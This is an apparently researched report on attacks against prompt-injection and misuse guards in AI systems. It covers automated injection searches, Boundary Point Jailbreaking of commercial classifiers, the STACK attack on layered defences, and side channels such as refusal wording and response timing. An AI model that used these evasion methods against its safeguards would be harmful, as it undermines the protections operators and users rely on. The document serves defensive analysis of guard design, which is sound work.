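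In other respects the contest was much easier than a real attack. Participants saw flags that the sender of a real email wouldn't see, and they never had to wait for the right request, because the simulated user made it on every attempt. The assistant read at most ten emails at once, whereas a real inbox may contain thousands that could be retrieved instead of the attacker's.

Participants also lost little when an attempt failed. If a guard flagged their email, they lost a minute and could try again without risking their account. In a real attack, somebody would probably notice long before one employee had received 1,655 suspicious emails. Contest emails did not have to look innocent to a human reader either, because success depended only on the flags.

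Participants and criminals also have different reasons to keep trying. The first phase paid $10,000 to the top four teams, or less than three cents per attempt, and the second offered $6,000 to the top three. The scoring rewarded teams for beating many combinations of scenario, model and defence. A thief who wants one company's confidential report needs to beat only one combination and can direct every attempt at it. If the report is very valuable, the thief also has reason to make far more attempts than a contestant who will probably win nothing.

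Contest data are also a limited test of guards. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, warns in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* that hacking contests typically have very narrow objectives that don't match real attacks, such as getting a model to output a fixed phrase. Sending an unauthorised email is closer to what a real attacker wants, but all 40 levels had that same aim. A guard could learn to recognise attempts to trigger that one action and still miss an email that persuades an assistant to approve an invoice or delete a file.

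Finally, both models were small and date from 2024, so the 36 levels solved out of 40 don't show how often people could hijack an assistant built on a current model. The more durable finding is that people beat several injection guards with only yes-or-no flags as feedback, without seeing a score or any of the assistant's output.

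## Automated injection attacks and the feedback they need

A program can run the same kind of search that people ran in LLMail-Inject. A language model writes an injection, software tries it on the target, and the model uses the result to write the next one. Four studies published between October 2025 and October 2026 tested such attacks. They gave their attackers very different amounts of information, which affects what the results mean for an operator who hides a guard's verdict.

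### What each attacker could see

The search that Nasr and colleagues ran against four guards received the most direct feedback from them. After every attempt, it got the guard's flag and confidence score as well as the assistant's output. One language model wrote new injections after reading earlier ones and their results, and another rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per task. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulations in which an agent handles work such as email, calendars and travel bookings, and attackers plant text in the material it reads.

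*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseSafe-Adapt, an attack on agents that browse the web for their users. The attack starts from an existing injection, usually one observed on a real website, and rewrites it after each failure. The attacker sees the agent's answer, its actions, and which parts of the attacker's goal remain unmet. If the goal were to find a private file and email it to someone, the attacker could learn that the agent had opened the file but not sent it. Each search allows 64 attempts, including the original injection.

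The other two attacks use reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write injections, rewarding it for successful attempts. In *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can read the defended model's output, but the training reduces each output to one bit that records whether the injection worked. After training on 100 examples, the attacking model gets ten tries at each test case.

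*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) presents AutoInject, in which the attacker finds out whether the agent carried out the injected action and, in the main experiments, whether the agent also completed the user's task. The attacker never sees the agent's output, and it has 260 queries for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

| Attack | Guard's verdict | Target's output | Outcome | Query limit |
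| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasr and colleagues' search | Flag and score | Yes | Success or failure | 800 per task |
| BrowseSafe-Adapt | None directly; the agent sees a notice when a page is blocked | Yes, with the agent's actions | Success, or which conditions are unmet | 64 per task |
| PISmith | None | Yes, reduced to one bit for training | Success or failure | 10 per test case, after training |
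| AutoInject | None | No | Success or failure, and usually whether the user's task was completed | 260 per pair of tasks |

PISmith's limit of ten queries doesn't count those used in training. Yin and colleagues report that their attack needed fewer queries in total than the search-based attacks they compared it with, which start over on every test case.

### How often the attacks succeeded

Nasr and colleagues' detailed results show how much each guard hindered the attacker and the user. The figures below are for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

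| Guard | Attack success rate | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians leave out tasks where the search failed, so they understate the work involved, especially for PIGuard. Even so, an attacker who beat a guard typically needed only a few dozen queries. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

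The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of guard. The search succeeded 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no guard, less often than against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind three of the four guards. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini left the rate at 75%.

BrowseSafe-Adapt shows how much a test with fixed injections can underestimate an agent's vulnerability. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded between 0.5% and 4% of the time, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. After revision, the rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Part of this rise comes from having up to 64 attempts instead of one. The comparison doesn't show how well 64 rewrites would have done without feedback.

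The attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change what the agent told its user. Against Claude Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe-Adapt achieved 41% of these goals but only 8% of those that required an action such as sending a message or altering a file. The lower figure is more relevant to the email assistant because its attacker wants it to forward a report.

The same paper tested one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a guard that the researchers had trained. The guard blocked about 95% of the pages containing original injections. After 64 attempts, the attack had still succeeded on 84% of tasks with the guard, compared with 94% without it. Nearly all of the successes with the guard came from pages it had passed. In the other 14, the guard blocked the page but the attacker still reached the goal, for instance because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

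PISmith's main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a language model trained to resist injections. Unlike a guard, it gives no separate verdict. Across 13 sets of questions and documents, a single injection worked 87% of the time on average, and at least one of ten worked almost every time. Yin and colleagues also tested several guards and other defences on a small model from Alibaba. None combined a low attack success rate with good performance on ordinary tasks.

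AutoInject succeeded on 58% of AgentDojo task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11% against GPT-5-nano. The best ready-made injections reached 24%, 20% and 2% against the same models. In a smaller test, AutoInject succeeded 13% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers accessed through a service that also applied Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. They think the guard probably lowered the result, but they report no matching test without it.

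These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, even on AgentDojo. PISmith's attacker, which succeeded against GPT-5-nano on 24% of single tries there, had trained on part of the benchmark, while AutoInject worked on each pair separately. The two attacks also used different models to write their injections. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence for the value of seeing the target's output.

### When nearly every attempt fails

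Suppose one injection in 1,000 gets past the guard and makes the email assistant forward the report. An attacker who tries 260 unrelated injections has about a 23% chance of at least one success. Otherwise, the attacker sees 260 failures that look the same and can't tell which of them, if any, got past the guard and almost worked on the model. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

The problem is easy to see in the training method that PISmith and AutoInject share, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The attacking model writes a group of injections, and each receives a reward *r*. In the simplest version, *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The method then calculates how much better or worse each injection did than its group:

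(*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If one injection in a group of ten succeeds, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The success scores +3 and each failure scores about −0.33, so training makes the model more likely to write injections like the successful one. If all ten fail, every reward equals the average, and the attacker gets no training signal from the ten queries.

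A visible verdict would break the tie if, say, three of the ten had passed the guard, and a score would also distinguish among the other seven. Nasr and colleagues write that with only a yes-or-no result, their own search would have no way to measure progress and would become essentially random. They therefore gave it the target's responses and a numerical rating.

Training can still fail when a few injections succeed. Yin and colleagues found that under standard training, the attack model repeated the few injections that worked with less and less variation, until it stopped exploring. The many failures also kept it from learning much from the successes. PISmith keeps the attempts varied and makes the model learn more from rare successes. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, this raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 87%.

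Standard training and PISmith received the same one bit of feedback per attempt, so the difference came from how the attacker used it. An operator who tests a defence against an attacker that learns poorly may conclude that one-bit feedback is harmless, even though a better learner could exploit it.

AutoInject adds to the feedback by having a separate language model compare each new injection with the best one so far and estimate which is more likely to work. This lets the attacker rank failed injections, although the estimate may be wrong. The target's operator can't withhold this information, because the attacker runs the model that produces it.

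The comparison helped more against the harder target. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it lowered AutoInject's success rate from 37% to 25% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 98% to 95% against GPT-4.1-nano. With the training also removed, the model simply wrote many injections and kept the best. This still succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, but only 17% against GPT-5-nano. An attacker can beat a weak target by trying many injections, with little need to learn from failures.

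### If the attacker sees only the final action

None of the four studies exactly reproduces the position of an outside sender who learns, at best, whether the confidential report arrives.

AutoInject without the comparison model comes fairly close. Its attacker saw only whether the injected action happened and whether the user's task was completed, and training on these outcomes raised success against GPT-5-nano from 17% to 25%. An attacker can therefore learn from final outcomes, even against a fairly resistant target. But an outside sender normally wouldn't know whether the user's task was completed, and a person who received 260 suspicious emails would probably notice.

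An attacker can avoid sending most of those emails by practising elsewhere. PISmith's attacking model trained on questions from one dataset and then succeeded on 12 other datasets against the same defended model. Its injections usually worked the first time, without feedback from the test cases. An attacker with a test account for the same product could practise this way.

Practising on a different model is less dependable. *Learning to Inject* developed injections against GPT-5-nano and then used them on other models. With one fixed goal and 16 banking tasks, the injections succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, but less than 8% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and two Gemini models. In a harder test on eight pairs of tasks from different areas, they succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the agent completed the user's own task only 7% of the time, down from 50%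 without an attack, so a real user might well have noticed something was wrong.

BrowseSafe-Adapt could return the agent to the same starting point after each failure, repeat the user's request and check exactly how far the attack had got. An attacker can do none of this in someone else's browser, so the published rates are most relevant to attackers who can test on a similar account.

The studies also don't show how much the guard's verdict helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues supplied the flag, the score and the assistant's output together. In BrowseSafe-Adapt's guarded test, the agent received a notice in place of each blocked page, and the attacker could probably infer the block from the agent's answer or actions. Neither study repeated its attack with only the verdict hidden, so neither estimates the effect of hiding it.

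### How much access a test should allow

Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be tested against attackers who know the design and have ample computing power. This follows a long tradition in security, which they trace to an 1883 work on military cryptography. They test whether a defence can be broken and explicitly leave aside how difficult it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day shouldn't count as secure just because the attack takes some effort.

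One of their tests shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs, since these probably came from an injection rather than the user. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% of the time with full knowledge. MELON's designers had published the method, so a test that withheld it from the attacker would have overstated the protection.

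Restricted access is also hard to guarantee over the life of a product. An operator who tested a guard only against attackers who could not see its scores would have to reconsider the result if the vendor began to offer scores, as Amazon did in June 2026.

A failed attack under tight restrictions is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have been poor. Both people and Nasr and colleagues' program attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each. Generous access partly compensates for the limits of current attack programs, because it lets a tester find weaknesses that a more skilled attacker might find with less information.

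The main objection is that such tests can assume abilities that real attackers lack. *Learning to Inject* criticises Nasr and colleagues' search for assuming that the attacker can read the assistant's full output, since someone who plants an injection in another person's data usually can't. It also criticises an earlier attack, RL-Hammer, which made training easier by adding a weaker model to the target's environment, a change an outsider could rarely make.

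Operators can overestimate their risk if they treat the result of a test that favours the attacker as a forecast. Suppose a company runs an internal assistant that outsiders can't sign up for, behind a guard that an attacker who sees its scores can beat in 46 queries. An outsider who sends three emails and gets no reply faces a much harder problem. If the company removed the guard because a study had "broken" it, it would lose the guard's protection against crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

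Injections collected from real websites aren't a reliable forecast either. The guard in *BrowseSafe++* blocked about 95% of the original injections, but the researchers had found most of their candidate pages with an existing injection classifier and text patterns. Injections that evaded both were unlikely to enter the collection. The researchers had also trained the guard on other examples from the same collection, which probably made the test easier.

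Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Testing with generous access is the better way to find out whether a determined attacker can get through at all, and an operator should assume that one can get past every guard in these studies. Deciding whether a guard is worth deploying requires a second test that grants only the access a likely attacker would have and counts the attempts needed.

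Whether a guard is worth using can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In the guarded test of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the guard lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points after eight attempts, from 79% to 60%, but by only 9 points after 64. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the guard, 91% compared with 98% without it. An operator who can stop an attacker early gets about twice the protection for the same loss of completed tasks, although a 60% success rate after eight attempts is still far too high for an assistant that can send confidential files.

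## Search with one bit per query against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers

Nasr and colleagues expected their search to become essentially random if it received only a yes-or-no result. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a search that works when the attacker learns only whether the guard flagged each query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search defeated two guards in commercial use.

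The researchers tested both misuse guards on questions about biological misuse. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules. The other was the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) is an automated search for a piece of text that stops the guard from flagging the harmful question that follows it. The search makes many small changes to the text and uses the guard's verdicts to find a version that works. The finished text also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used, which makes it a *universal* jailbreak.

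### Costs and scores

| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model behind the guard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Date of the version attacked | 27 Nov 2025 | 6–7 Nov 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

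Davies and colleagues also attacked a simple guard they made by prompting a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer "block" or "allow". This took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, and attacking the commercial guards took roughly 22 to 32 times as many. The extra queries cost little, at about 2,000 per dollar for Claude and 3,800 per dollar for GPT-5.

The number of queries is a bigger obstacle than the price. All 839 participants in LLMail-Inject together made fewer attempts than BPJ used against either company's classifier. At that contest's limit of one attempt per minute, 660,000 queries would take a team about 15 months.

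The search depended on the verdicts. When Davies and colleagues tried random pieces of text against the simple guard without learning from the failures, none succeeded.

The scores measure how much harmful detail the answers contained. Each question has a rubric listing specific technical details, and an answer scores higher if it includes more of them. An average of 75.6% therefore doesn't mean the attacker got answers to 75.6% of the questions. The averages also leave out attempts that the guard blocked or the main model refused, so the average over all attempts is lower.

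The two companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own guard and AISI wrote a different set for OpenAI's. When the attacker used basic techniques such as prompting the model again, Claude's average score rose from 25.5% to 68%, and its best score within 50 queries rose from 39.9% to 80.4%. The text had already got past the guard in these cases, so the lower scores probably reflect a lack of detail in Claude's answers more than blocking by the guard.

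### Conditions of the test

The researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. BPJ triggers many flags, and Davies and colleagues think an ordinary account would probably lose access before the search finished.

The $330 and $210 also leave out labour. Developing BPJ took months, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an article for general readers, says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. AISI withheld some details of the method and did not release its code. Constitutional Classifiers are meant to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and BPJ's success doesn't show that they fail to do that. But most of the work only has to be done once. Someone who already had working software could attack an updated guard for little more than the price of the queries.

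BPJ attacked only the guard. To stop Claude and GPT-5 themselves from refusing, the researchers added a simple jailbreak that people had found separately. AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the guards. Automated searches had beaten Anthropic's guard before, with human help. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that government testers had used one to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that BPJ was the first automated attack they knew of to beat these guards without a weaker jailbreak to start from.

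Davies and colleagues assumed a deterministic guard, which always gives the same verdict on the same text. They did not test guards whose verdicts are highly random.

Both companies replicated the attack and said they were working on mitigations. The abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* for the machine learning conference ICML 2026 no longer mentions GPT-5, but it still includes the claim about Constitutional Classifiers and the recommendation to monitor many interactions together.

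Anthropic's researchers later ran BPJ themselves in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They obtained 135 pieces of text from a single run and tested them with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models. The latest deployed classifier failed to flag 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model, so it caught at most two of the 25 on any model. The attack was therefore still effective in a single interaction in May 2026, but the experiment didn't test whether Anthropic would have banned the attacker's account.

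### Activation probes and retraining

After replicating BPJ, Anthropic shared three preliminary findings about defences, which Davies and colleagues report without figures. One is that activation probes may resist this kind of attack better than classifiers that read text. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation. Anthropic suggests that attackers may find it harder to find text that misleads a probe.

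*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to the text classifier, and the final score is a weighted average of both. The probe uses numbers the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation, and Anthropic puts the whole system's extra computation at about 1%. Mistakes also overlapped less between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, so an attacker who fools one part may still fail against the other.

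People made about 198,000 attempts to break this system and found no universal jailbreak. That was less than a third of the number of queries BPJ used against the system's predecessor, so the result is weak evidence about how the system would do against a long automated search.

Probes can also do worse than text classifiers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared a probe with an 8-billion-parameter guard model on two old open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. An automated search produced fluent jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. The guard model blocked 96% of the jailbreaks on both models, while the probe blocked 49% on Llama and none on Vicuna. On the original requests, the probe blocked 94% and 89%. The search was not BPJ, and the probe read a single layer, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer of a much newer model. Still, an operator can't assume that a probe will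 be robust just because it reads activations.

Anthropic also found that training a classifier on successful BPJ texts may help it detect new ones. Microsoft did something similar when it added a blocklist between the two phases of LLMail-Inject. The attacker can then run the search again on the retrained guard. AISI calls BPJ a general method that companies can't stop with a single patch, and doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough.

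### Random verdicts

Anthropic also found that choosing randomly between two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even if BPJ can beat each one separately. A text that gets past only one of them passes about half the time, so the attacker has to get past both for reliable results.

If the guard picks one of the two classifiers at random for every query, the attacker can detect this by repeating a text. If the classifiers disagree on the text, eight repeats have a 99.2% chance of producing both verdicts. The attacker can then distinguish texts that fool neither classifier, one or both, which is more than one verdict from one classifier would reveal. Getting this information takes more queries, but an attacker who can try twice may be content with a text that works half the time.

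A guard could also give wrong verdicts on purpose. Suppose that each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the attacker sends the same text *n* times and believes the majority. The majority can mislead only if at least half the verdicts are wrong, which is 30 percentage points more than expected. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of this to

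exp(−2*n* × 0.3²) = exp(−0.18*n*).

The limit falls below 1% when *n* is greater than ln(100) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 25.6, so the majority result from 26 repeats is at least 99% reliable. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that 13 repeats are enough.

If an attacker repeated every query in the search against Anthropic's guard 26 times, the search would take about 17 million queries and cost $8,580. A criminal group could still afford this, but the number of flags would also rise 26-fold, giving Anthropic far more chances to notice. The real increase might be smaller because a search can recover from some wrong verdicts. Even if the attacker wanted a 99% chance that all 660,000 majority verdicts were right, 101 repeats of each query would be enough, since the number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required.

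Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker if the guard's error is fixed for each text. The guard could use a secret key to decide which texts get a wrong verdict, so that the same text always gets the same answer. The attacker can try slightly different versions of the text, each with its own error, but the correct verdict might also differ between versions. The average verdict describes the group of similar texts and can't establish the correct verdict on any one of them.

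A harmful request passes the guard one time in five if errors are fresh on each query. If errors are fixed for each request, one in five harmful requests passes every time, so the attacker can look for one and keep using it.

A more careful defender would block some acceptable text at random but never pass unacceptable text. If the guard draws these errors anew for each query, they are easier for the attacker to handle, because a single pass proves that the guard accepts the text. If the guard wrongly blocks 20% of acceptable queries, an acceptable text has only a 0.8% chance of being blocked three times in a row.

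### The cost to honest users

Wrong verdicts also block harmless requests. In the table, the guard can wrongly block or wrongly allow a request, with errors occurring independently on each query, and the number of repeats comes from the exact calculation.

| Chance of a wrong verdict | Repeats for a 99% reliable majority | Harmless requests blocked per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
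| 5% | 3 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 13 | 200,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38% in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use. Even a 1% error rate would block more than twice as many requests as the first version's increase in refusals, while barely slowing an attacker down.

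The guard could restrict its errors to borderline cases, where an attacker's search is likely to spend most of its queries. If Anthropic's system made errors only in the 5.5% of conversations that the probe marks as suspicious, a 20% error rate would block about 11,000 harmless requests per million. That is far fewer than the 200,000 it would block if it made errors at that rate across all requests, but still about 22 times as many as the system flagged in the trial.

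Honest users, like attackers, can get around fresh errors by trying again. Fixed errors are worse for honest users, because an identical request always fails and the user has to guess that rewording might help. A developer who investigates a complaint may find nothing in the text to explain the block.

An operator willing to block more harmless requests could lower the guard's threshold instead. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, giving its classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of other models. Unlike random blocks, which can affect any user, the extra blocks from a lower threshold fall on requests that resemble prohibited ones, and some of them stop real attacks.

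### What carries over to injection guards

AISI says that BPJ matters to anyone trying to secure an AI system, but AISI didn't test it on an injection guard. The finding most likely to carry over to such guards is that an attacker can learn from verdicts alone. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns the same kind of one-bit verdict that BPJ used, so an operator can't assume that hiding a guard's scores protects it from automated search.

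The universal jailbreaks also suggest that a text that hides one malicious instruction from a guard might hide others. If so, an attacker could search for such a text once, on a test account, and reuse it in emails to many users of the same guard. Nobody knows whether this would work as well for injections, where the guard has to judge who is entitled to give an instruction.

Zhu and colleagues found that BPJ's text reduced the three models' accuracy on science questions by less than 5%. They think the models could ignore the added text and answer the question. This is some evidence against the concern that wording that fools a guard will also make an injection less effective. But the questions were harmless and came from the user, whereas an injected email has to make the assistant do something its user didn't ask for. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of other jailbreaks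 lowered performance by 40% on average.

The query counts for the two commercial misuse guards don't apply to injection guards, which may be much easier to beat. Nasr and colleagues' tests suggest this, since they took only a few dozen queries, although their search also received scores and outputs. BPJ's texts look like random characters and words, so the recipient of an email would probably notice them, and a filter for improbable text might catch them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, such a filter blocked every request with one machine-generated ending but none of the fluent jailbreaks, so an attacker who could write fluently would get past it.

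LLMail-Inject partly tests Anthropic's suggestion about probes, because one of its defenses, TaskTracker, also reads a model's activations. The two best teams each beat TaskTracker on at least half of the levels where it was the only defense, with far fewer attempts than BPJ needed.

Random errors are especially risky for an injection guard because the attacker can send the same email to several people. If each copy of a malicious email has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing the guard, an attacker who sends it to ten employees has an 89% chance of getting at least one copy through.

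## Concealing which layer blocked a request

Boundary Point Jailbreaking searched for a way past a single guard. When a system has several layers of defence, the operator can hide which one blocked a request by making every refusal look the same. The attacker still learns that the request failed.

The main evidence comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers built and broke a layered system, then recommended that operators hide which layer blocked a request.

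### A system with two guards

In FAR.AI's system, an input guard reads the user's request, a language model answers it, and an output guard reads the answer. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which may also refuse by itself. Each guard gives a score between 0 and 1, and the user receives the model's answer only if

input score < input threshold, and output score < output threshold.

The study's best guard was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, given a prompt that asked whether a text was dangerous and included a few examples. It outperformed five alternatives, including ShieldGemma, which Google had trained for this task from the same base model. The researchers set the thresholds so that the system blocked 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most applications. The test therefore favoured the defender.

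They tested the system on ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no innocent purpose. An existing attack, which rewords each request up to 40 times to make it more persuasive, worked on 99% of the requests without guards and on none with them. STACK finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results into one request. In the best of four runs, it succeeded on 71% of the requests with both guards on. The attack from that run did only slightly better with the guards removed, so most of the shortfall from 99% came from the attack's added text interfering with the model's answer.

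The attacker in this test could tell whether the input guard, the model or the output guard had stopped each request. This helps the attacker because the layers run in a fixed order, so an attacker learns nothing about the later layers until a request passes the input guard, and can reach the output guard only through what the model writes. McKenzie and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a request, and that an outsider could infer this for GPT-5. Working layer by layer, they found weaknesses in both products, and the companies fixed some of them. Anthropic's API still marks a classifier's refusal with a distinct stop reason.

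### What the gap between 71% and 33% measures

The researchers also tried a transfer attack, which they developed on a substitute system. The substitute had the same layout as the target, but its guards ran on a Qwen3 model with a much simpler prompt. The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests, and during those attempts the researchers did not need to know which layer of the target had refused.

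The difference of 38 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of hiding the layer, because the two attacks differed in several other ways.

| | Layer identifiable | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System used for development | The target | A substitute with different guards |
| Feedback from the guards during development | Flag or pass | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Search runs against the input and output guards | 20 and 60 | 10 and 10 |
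| Computing time | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |
| Success on ClearHarm | 71%, best of four | 33% |

The transfer attacker received more detailed feedback, but it came from substitute guards rather than the target's own, and the attacker used about 1/34 of the computing time. More computing time or substitutes closer to the target's guards might have raised the 33% figure.

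However, to save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the transfer attack's texts by testing candidates against each of the target's guards separately, which an attacker couldn't do if the layers were hidden. An attacker who sees only the final result would have to test the texts in pairs, one for each guard. With ten candidates for each guard, 20 separate tests become up to 100 combined ones. An attacker limited to 20 tests might have chosen worse texts and had a success rate below 33%.

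Success also depended on the target. When the researchers repeated the first attack on other models and a broader set of harmful requests, the success rate stayed above 30% even in the worst case. The 71% therefore applies only to one system and one set of requests, and some of the other results may have been much closer to the transfer attack's 33%.

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, describes knowledge of the blocking layer as "critical to STACK's effectiveness". The attack as the researchers wrote it did need this knowledge. But they never ran the same search on the same target with the layer hidden, so the study can't show how much less effective a redesigned attack would be without it. A direct test would allow the same number of queries in both conditions and change only whether refusals reveal the blocking layer.

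The work on Claude Opus 4 shows that knowing which layer blocked a request isn't always enough to improve an attack. An automated search that started from scratch made no progress against the input guard because every attempt was blocked, which left no signal to guide the search. The search became useful only after people had found a partly successful attack by hand.

### Making refusals look alike

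A guard's stock sentence is easy to tell from a model's own refusals, which vary in wording. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that when a guard flags something, the system could instruct the main model to write a refusal. The model then has to generate a short response for each flag, which a stored sentence would avoid. These refusals may still differ from the model's spontaneous ones in length or tone, and an attacker who collected enough examples might learn to distinguish them. McKenzie and colleagues did not test this.

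An operator could instead replace the model's refusals with the guard's stock sentence. The system would then need another classifier to recognise those refusals, and users would lose any explanation or partial help the model had offered.

Uniform refusals also make it harder for the operator to see whether a guard is working. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests as images to the same model behind two different guards. The system refused all 100 with a guard that could read images, and 91 with a guard that could read only text. The totals were similar, but the first guard blocked 99 of the requests itself, while the text-only guard blocked none and the model made all 91 refusals.

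Each guard returned a fixed sentence, so Zhang and colleagues could separate the refusals just by counting exact matches. A system that disguises its refusals needs to record which layer blocked the request before it replaces the response. This takes little effort, but support staff will depend on the record because a customer who complains about a mistaken refusal can no longer tell them whether a guard or the model caused it.

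Wording that disguises which layer blocked a request may not stop a determined outsider from finding out. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) found a way to distinguish between guard and model refusals from outside a deployed system and used it to select an attack.

Prompt injection adds a difficulty, because a model that resists an injection doesn't refuse anything. An email assistant that ignores a malicious instruction still summarises the rest of the message. If the guard withholds the message, the summary leaves it out. An attacker with a test account can therefore ask for a summary and see which happened. To hide the difference, the operator would have to leave out messages that the model had handled safely, or describe withheld messages without letting the model read them. If the assistant left out messages without a notice, a user might never learn of a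 genuine invoice that had triggered the guard.

### Removing differences in response time

Even when refusals have identical wording, response time is a side channel that can reveal which layer blocked the request. An input guard can reject a request before the model writes anything, while an output guard runs only after the model has answered. McKenzie and colleagues propose running every request through all the stages, even after an early stage has flagged it.

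Suppose the input guard takes 0.2 seconds and the output guard 0.3. The model needs one second to write a refusal and ten to write a full answer. The table gives the time before the user sees a refusal.

| What happens to the request | Stop at the first flag | Run every stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input guard flags it; the model would have refused | 0.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Input guard flags it; the model would have answered | 0.2 s | 10.5 s |
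| Input guard passes it; the model refuses | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Input guard passes it; the model answers; output guard flags the answer | 10.5 s | 10.5 s |

If the system stops at the first flag, an attacker can tell from the response time which layer blocked the request. If every stage runs, the attacker can no longer identify the layer this way, but can tell whether the model was willing to answer. For a request that the input guard flagged, a long wait would reveal that the model was willing, which stopping early would have hidden. Holding every refusal until 10.5 seconds had passed would conceal both facts. Since real answers vary in length, the operator would have to hold refusals for as long as the longest answer takes or accept that some information leaks.

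Generating an answer to every flagged request would add little computation in ordinary use. Anthropic's newer classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in its trial, which would mean at most 500 extra answers per million requests. An automated search would add many more. BPJ sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's guard, and the company would have had to generate an answer to every one that the guard flagged.

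A deliberate delay may take less computation. *Mirage* (2026) describes this approach for the caches that language model services use to avoid repeating work. A response that uses cached work arrives sooner, so an attacker can use the timing to learn what is in the cache. Mirage still uses the cache but delays the reply to match the timing of one produced without the cache. The user sees only the timing, so the delay conceals as much as repeating the work would. An operator could likewise stop a flagged request at the guard and send the refusal later, though the method in *Mirage* was designed for caches, not guards. Honest users whose requests the guard flags by mistake would wait just as long.

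For an email assistant, a delay is also safer than running every stage, which would give the model the malicious messages the guard is meant to block. The operator would have to prevent the model from sending email or changing anything during this extra run, and then discard the result.

The largest delay comes from hiding the output guard in a chatbot that displays its answer as the model writes it. If the guard interrupts an answer halfway, the user can see which layer acted. To prevent this, the chatbot must hold back every answer until the guard has checked all of it. In the example, someone with a harmless question would wait 10.5 seconds to see the first word. FAR.AI's output guards read only complete answers, so the study did not measure what happens when a guard checks an answer as it appears.

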